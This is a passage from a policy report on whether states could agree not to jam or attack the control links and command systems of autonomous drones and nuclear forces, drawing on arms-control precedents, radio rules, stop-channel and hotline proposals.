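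Uncertainty doesn't always make leaders rash. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that many warnings about AI and escalation rely on strongly negative assumptions about how people behave when they are unsure. A leader who has lost contact with some weapons might hold back the rest. But leaders can exploit the other side's fear of losing control. Bracken expects future crises to include "nuclear head games", in which a government moves weapons or raises its alert level to persuade its opponent to back down before something goes wrong.

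Iran's experience in 2026 suggests that breaking a country's chain of command may not bring peace. Iranian forces retaliated despite losing their leaders, and two weeks into the ceasefire, American negotiators feared that nobody in Tehran had the power to accept a deal. Axios' *Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks* (2026) quotes a US official as saying that Iran's generals and negotiators were divided and that neither group could reach the supreme leader.

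The case for jamming a swarm that lands when it loses contact is much stronger than the case for destroying a country's command system. A side that has only jammed a link can switch off the jammer when a truce begins, so the enemy can recall its weapons. If it has bombed the relay and killed the staff at the command post, it may have to wait for the weapons to run out of fuel.

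## Could states agree not to attack oversight systems?

A government that fears losing control of its own weapons could ask its rivals not to interfere with its control links, and offer the same in return. No treaty specifically protects the links of conventional autonomous weapons, but states have made promises about missile-warning systems, the satellites that monitor arms treaties, and radio in general. Those promises show what an agreement on control links would need in order to last.

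### Missile-warning systems

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Article 3 requires each to notify the other immediately if it sees signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war, but it does not forbid the interference.

A dead radar might mean a fault, a third country's meddling or the first minute of an attack. Both sides gained because the side with the dead radar could ask about it, and the other could deny responsibility before anyone acted. A radar's owner usually notices when it stops working, and the owner did not have to prove who was to blame before sending a message.

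Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Article 3 has worked, because governments seldom publish such messages. The agreement has no end date, and the two governments reaffirmed it in a later agreement on notifying each other of missile launches, part of which Russian Life (2009) reprinted. Washington and Moscow still exchange launch notifications, according to Dumbacher (2026), in *Nukes Without Limits?*

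### Satellites that monitor treaties

The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it and the United States promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", the satellites and other sensors used to check compliance. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, repeated this promise in Article X and also banned concealment that would impede these sensors.

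According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, both countries relied on their own technical means for most of the information they needed to check compliance. Each therefore risked losing that information if the other retaliated. Dumbacher adds that the promise reassured both governments that nobody was attacking their early-warning systems.

A satellite operator would notice a blinded camera but might at first suspect a fault. New START set up a commission where either side could raise such problems. Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, a reprinted Foreign Affairs essay, proposes putting cheap warning sensors on new satellites and comparing their readings, so that operators could tell interference from a malfunction.

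Majalla reports that every major arms control agreement after the early 1970s included this promise. It was also less demanding for governments than on-site inspections, which stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.

However, the ABM Treaty ended in 2002 after the United States withdrew, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia says it will respect New START's central numerical limits for as long as the United States does. That commitment does not cover satellites, and FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that Russia's original offer was "without verification". Dumbacher writes that if a warning satellite goes blind now, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way, and lists a renewed promise of non-interference among the priorities for American negotiators.

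Even while New START was in force, Article X protected satellites only as a means of verifying the treaty, so it didn't cover a satellite that merely relayed a drone's video. Majalla calls for a global peacetime treaty that would include China and cover all government and commercial satellites. It describes such a treaty as nearly impossible to enforce during a war, when satellites become tempting targets.

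*Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Acton and MacDonald, 2021) proposes keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites. A zone could not stop a determined attacker, but it would give the satellite's owner time to try to evade the attack. The paper recommends that governments negotiate the zones before a war, because doing so during one would be nearly impossible.

### Radio, and the military exception

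Article 45 of the constitution of the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio use, comes closest to a general ban on jamming. It requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid harmful interference with the radio services of other member states that follow the rules. Radio waves cross borders, so every country depends on its neighbours' restraint. Jakhu argues in *Dispute Resolution Under the ITU Agreements* that no meaningful activity in space is possible without interference-free frequencies.

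Receivers in several places can locate a jammer by taking bearings on it. Members of the International Telecommunication Union agree to inform and help one another when someone breaks the rules, and they can take disputes to arbitration. But under Article 48 of the union's constitution, they "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Military stations must still take measures against harmful interference "so far as possible", but this does little to restrict jammers, whose purpose is to interfere.

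The rules work reasonably well where everyone wants clear channels, as in civil aviation and broadcasting, but they have not stopped Russian jamming from disrupting flights around the Baltic. To protect a weapon's control link, states would need a new rule that overrides the military exception.

### Putting nuclear command off limits

Several experts want a stricter rule for NC3, because an attack on it could make a government think a nuclear strike is coming. In 2014 Richard Danzig of the Center for a New American Security proposed that the United States, China and Russia promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, according to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018)

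NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) came out of a dialogue between American and Russian experts. It proposes banning even spying inside the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks, in peacetime and in periods of tension, because a victim who finds an intruder cannot quickly tell spying from sabotage. It would also require the officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent. The report concedes that reliable verification may be impossible.

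Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that states might be able to enforce such a promise without verifying it, because a government tempted to break in would risk the victim finding the intrusion and responding in kind. Some evidence suggests that such promises can work. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their countries would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, and three years later American counterintelligence officials reported less Chinese activity than before the agreement.

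In discussions for a Carnegie Endowment study by Levite and colleagues (2021), American and Chinese experts disagreed about a ban. The Chinese participants generally welcomed restraint because they thought the United States was able and willing to penetrate China's systems in a war. The Americans feared that a ban would weaken deterrence and doubted that China would keep its word.

Iore (2025), in *Attacking the Brain*, envisages a full treaty protecting radars, networks and key personnel. It would cover more of the oversight infrastructure than most proposals do. Iore accepts that distrust makes a binding treaty impossible for now and suggests starting with hotlines and unilateral steps.

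### Does the same logic apply to drones?

NTI says its proposal does not imply that attacks on non-nuclear command systems are acceptable, but it bases its case for a ban on the unique danger that interfering with nuclear systems could cause catastrophic escalation. With most conventional drones, the side that cuts the link is immediately safer.

Acton's point about enforcement shows the difference. A government has reason to keep its promise if:

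chance of being identified × cost of the response > gain from cheating

Suppose a government would gain 5 units of military value by hacking an enemy's NC3, but the victim has a 30 per cent chance of identifying it and would respond in a way that made it lose 100 units. The expected loss is 30 units, so the government should leave the system alone. In the previous section's example, the defender saved 8 units by jamming a swarm that lands when it loses contact. Even if everyone knew who was jamming, a response would have to inflict a loss of more than 8 units to deter the defender. Jamming the defender's drones in return would inflict almost no extra loss, because its enemy is probably jamming them already.

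Levite and colleagues list four ways to protect the core of an NC3 system from cyber intrusion. In the right-hand column, this report applies them to armed drones, which reveals further problems.

| Rule for NC3 | Problem if applied to armed drones |
|---|---|
| Both sides agree on a general description of what is off limits | Relays, antennas and control stations also serve ordinary troops |
| Each side lists systems that the other must leave alone | The list tells the enemy what to attack if the promise fails |
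| The victim complains and the intruder withdraws | The drone may have crashed or struck before the complaint arrives |
| The promise applies only in peacetime | It lapses just when armed drones most need supervision |

Soldiers with a jammer on their vehicle may have no other protection against a drone that is seconds away. A ban on attacking oversight systems would let them fire a shotgun at the drone but not jam its link, though both acts serve the same purpose. Few armies would accept that. Acton suggests that a head of government approve each cyber operation against nuclear systems, but a head of government could not approve each use of a jammer.

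The satellite terminal that carries a drone's video may also carry artillery orders and soldiers' messages. A rule against attacking the terminal would protect all of them. If the rule protected only the drone's traffic, the enemy would have to pick that traffic out of an encrypted stream. Iore points out that treaties already regulate goods with both civilian and military uses, such as chemicals. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant, though, while a signal's purpose can change from one second to the next.

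If states agreed not to attack nuclear command satellites, an army would have good reason to route its drone communications through them for protection. New START dealt with a similar problem by forbidding each side to base nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers at the same air base, unless both agreed otherwise. NTI recommends separating nuclear from conventional command systems where possible, but admits that complete separation would be expensive.

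Blame for an attack can be hard to assign. An operator who loses a drone's signal may not know whether the cause was an enemy jammer, a friendly one, a hill or the satellite company. Cyber intrusions are even harder to trace. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had broken into military networks and assumed Iraq was responsible. Acton recounts that the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

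The case for banning attacks on oversight systems is strongest for weapons that become more dangerous to both sides when they lose contact with their operators, such as an armed patrol boat near a disputed border or an underwater drone that can stay at sea for months. In peacetime, neither government wants such a weapon to start a war by accident, and neither needs to jam it in self-defence. An agreement limited to these weapons might hold until fighting began.

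### Protecting only the stop channel

States could agree to protect a narrow channel for stop and recall orders while leaving armies free to jam video and steering commands. This idea comes from this report's analysis, not an existing proposal. The International Telecommunication Union's rules on distress calls offer a partial model. Radio stations must accept distress calls "with absolute priority" whatever their origin, and member states agree to take steps to prevent false ones.

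The defender would give up little by leaving a gap in its jamming. Ukrainian drones use frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, so a jammer covering that range could leave 1 MHz clear and still block almost 99.9 per cent of it. The gap might have to be wider, because real jammers spill some power into neighbouring frequencies. In return, the weapon's owner could still use the gap to call off a strike on a bus or bring its drones home when a truce began.

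The main danger is that the owner would use the channel for other orders. Identifying any square metre on Earth takes 49 bits, so a 256-bit stop message has room for five target positions. A genuine message contains an authentication code that looks random to anyone without the key, so the owner could hide the positions there. Limiting the channel's speed would therefore not prevent abuse.

Engineers could examine a captured drone to see whether its software accepts anything except stop and recall orders on that channel. One proven breach would give the enemy good reason to jam the channel from then on, so the drone's owner would gain a brief advantage but lose a safety mechanism. Fear of that loss might deter a cautious army from cheating, much as Acton expects fear of retaliation to protect NC3, but an army about to lose a battle could still decide to cheat.

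With the video jammed, the operator would usually need a report from a scout or a neighbouring unit before using the channel. The channel would be most useful at a ceasefire, when the owner wants every weapon to stop and does not need to see individual targets.

### Declaring what a weapon will do

An army could also announce before a crisis how its weapons behave when they lose contact. There is a precedent for the wider principle in Article VIII of New START, which required a party whose actions might look ambiguous to take steps to make them more predictable, such as providing information in advance. Extending that principle to weapons that lose contact is this report's own analysis. The CCW talks, which continue for two more years, could produce a standard form for such declarations.

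If a munition's owner declared that it lands after five minutes of jamming, defenders could better judge whether jamming it over a town was safe. If the munition attacked something instead, they could argue that the owner had misled them. But defenders would also learn how long to jam, so an army that expects heavy jamming will prefer secrecy.

A state could reveal less by declaring only an upper limit, for example that none of its weapons will choose a new target after ten minutes without contact. The enemy would not know whether a particular drone lands as soon as it loses contact or searches for nine more minutes, but neighbouring countries would know the longest it could keep choosing targets. Anyone who captured a drone could check its setting, though a later software update could change the setting.

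### A hotline for lost weapons

States could use a hotline without agreeing to stop jamming. The NTI report recommends using the existing US–Russian cyber hotline within hours of a suspected incident involving nuclear systems. It also suggests giving notice of cyber exercises, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. This section extends the hotline idea to conventional weapons that have lost contact. The owner would report the weapon's type, last known position and heading, remaining endurance, and what it is programmed to do when it loses its link.

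A delay of hours would be acceptable for an underwater drone but far too long for most flying weapons. A drone flying at 150 km/h would get from Ust-Luga to the Auvere power station in Estonia in under 20 minutes. A useful hotline would have to connect air-defence centres directly and let an officer send a short standard message without asking a minister.

Calling a neutral neighbour is the easiest option for an army at war, because the drone's owner could do it without telling the enemy anything. But the owner can report a problem only if it knows about one. If a drone is flying a preset route with no communications link, its owner can't tell that spoofing has pushed it off course. The neighbour whose radar picks up the drone would have to call the owner instead, and the owner might have no way to stop the drone.

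Governments should settle the details of a shared communication line before they need it. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile-warning data around the clock. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the project stalled because of disputes over taxes and liability and Russian concerns about American missile defence, and that an attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed.
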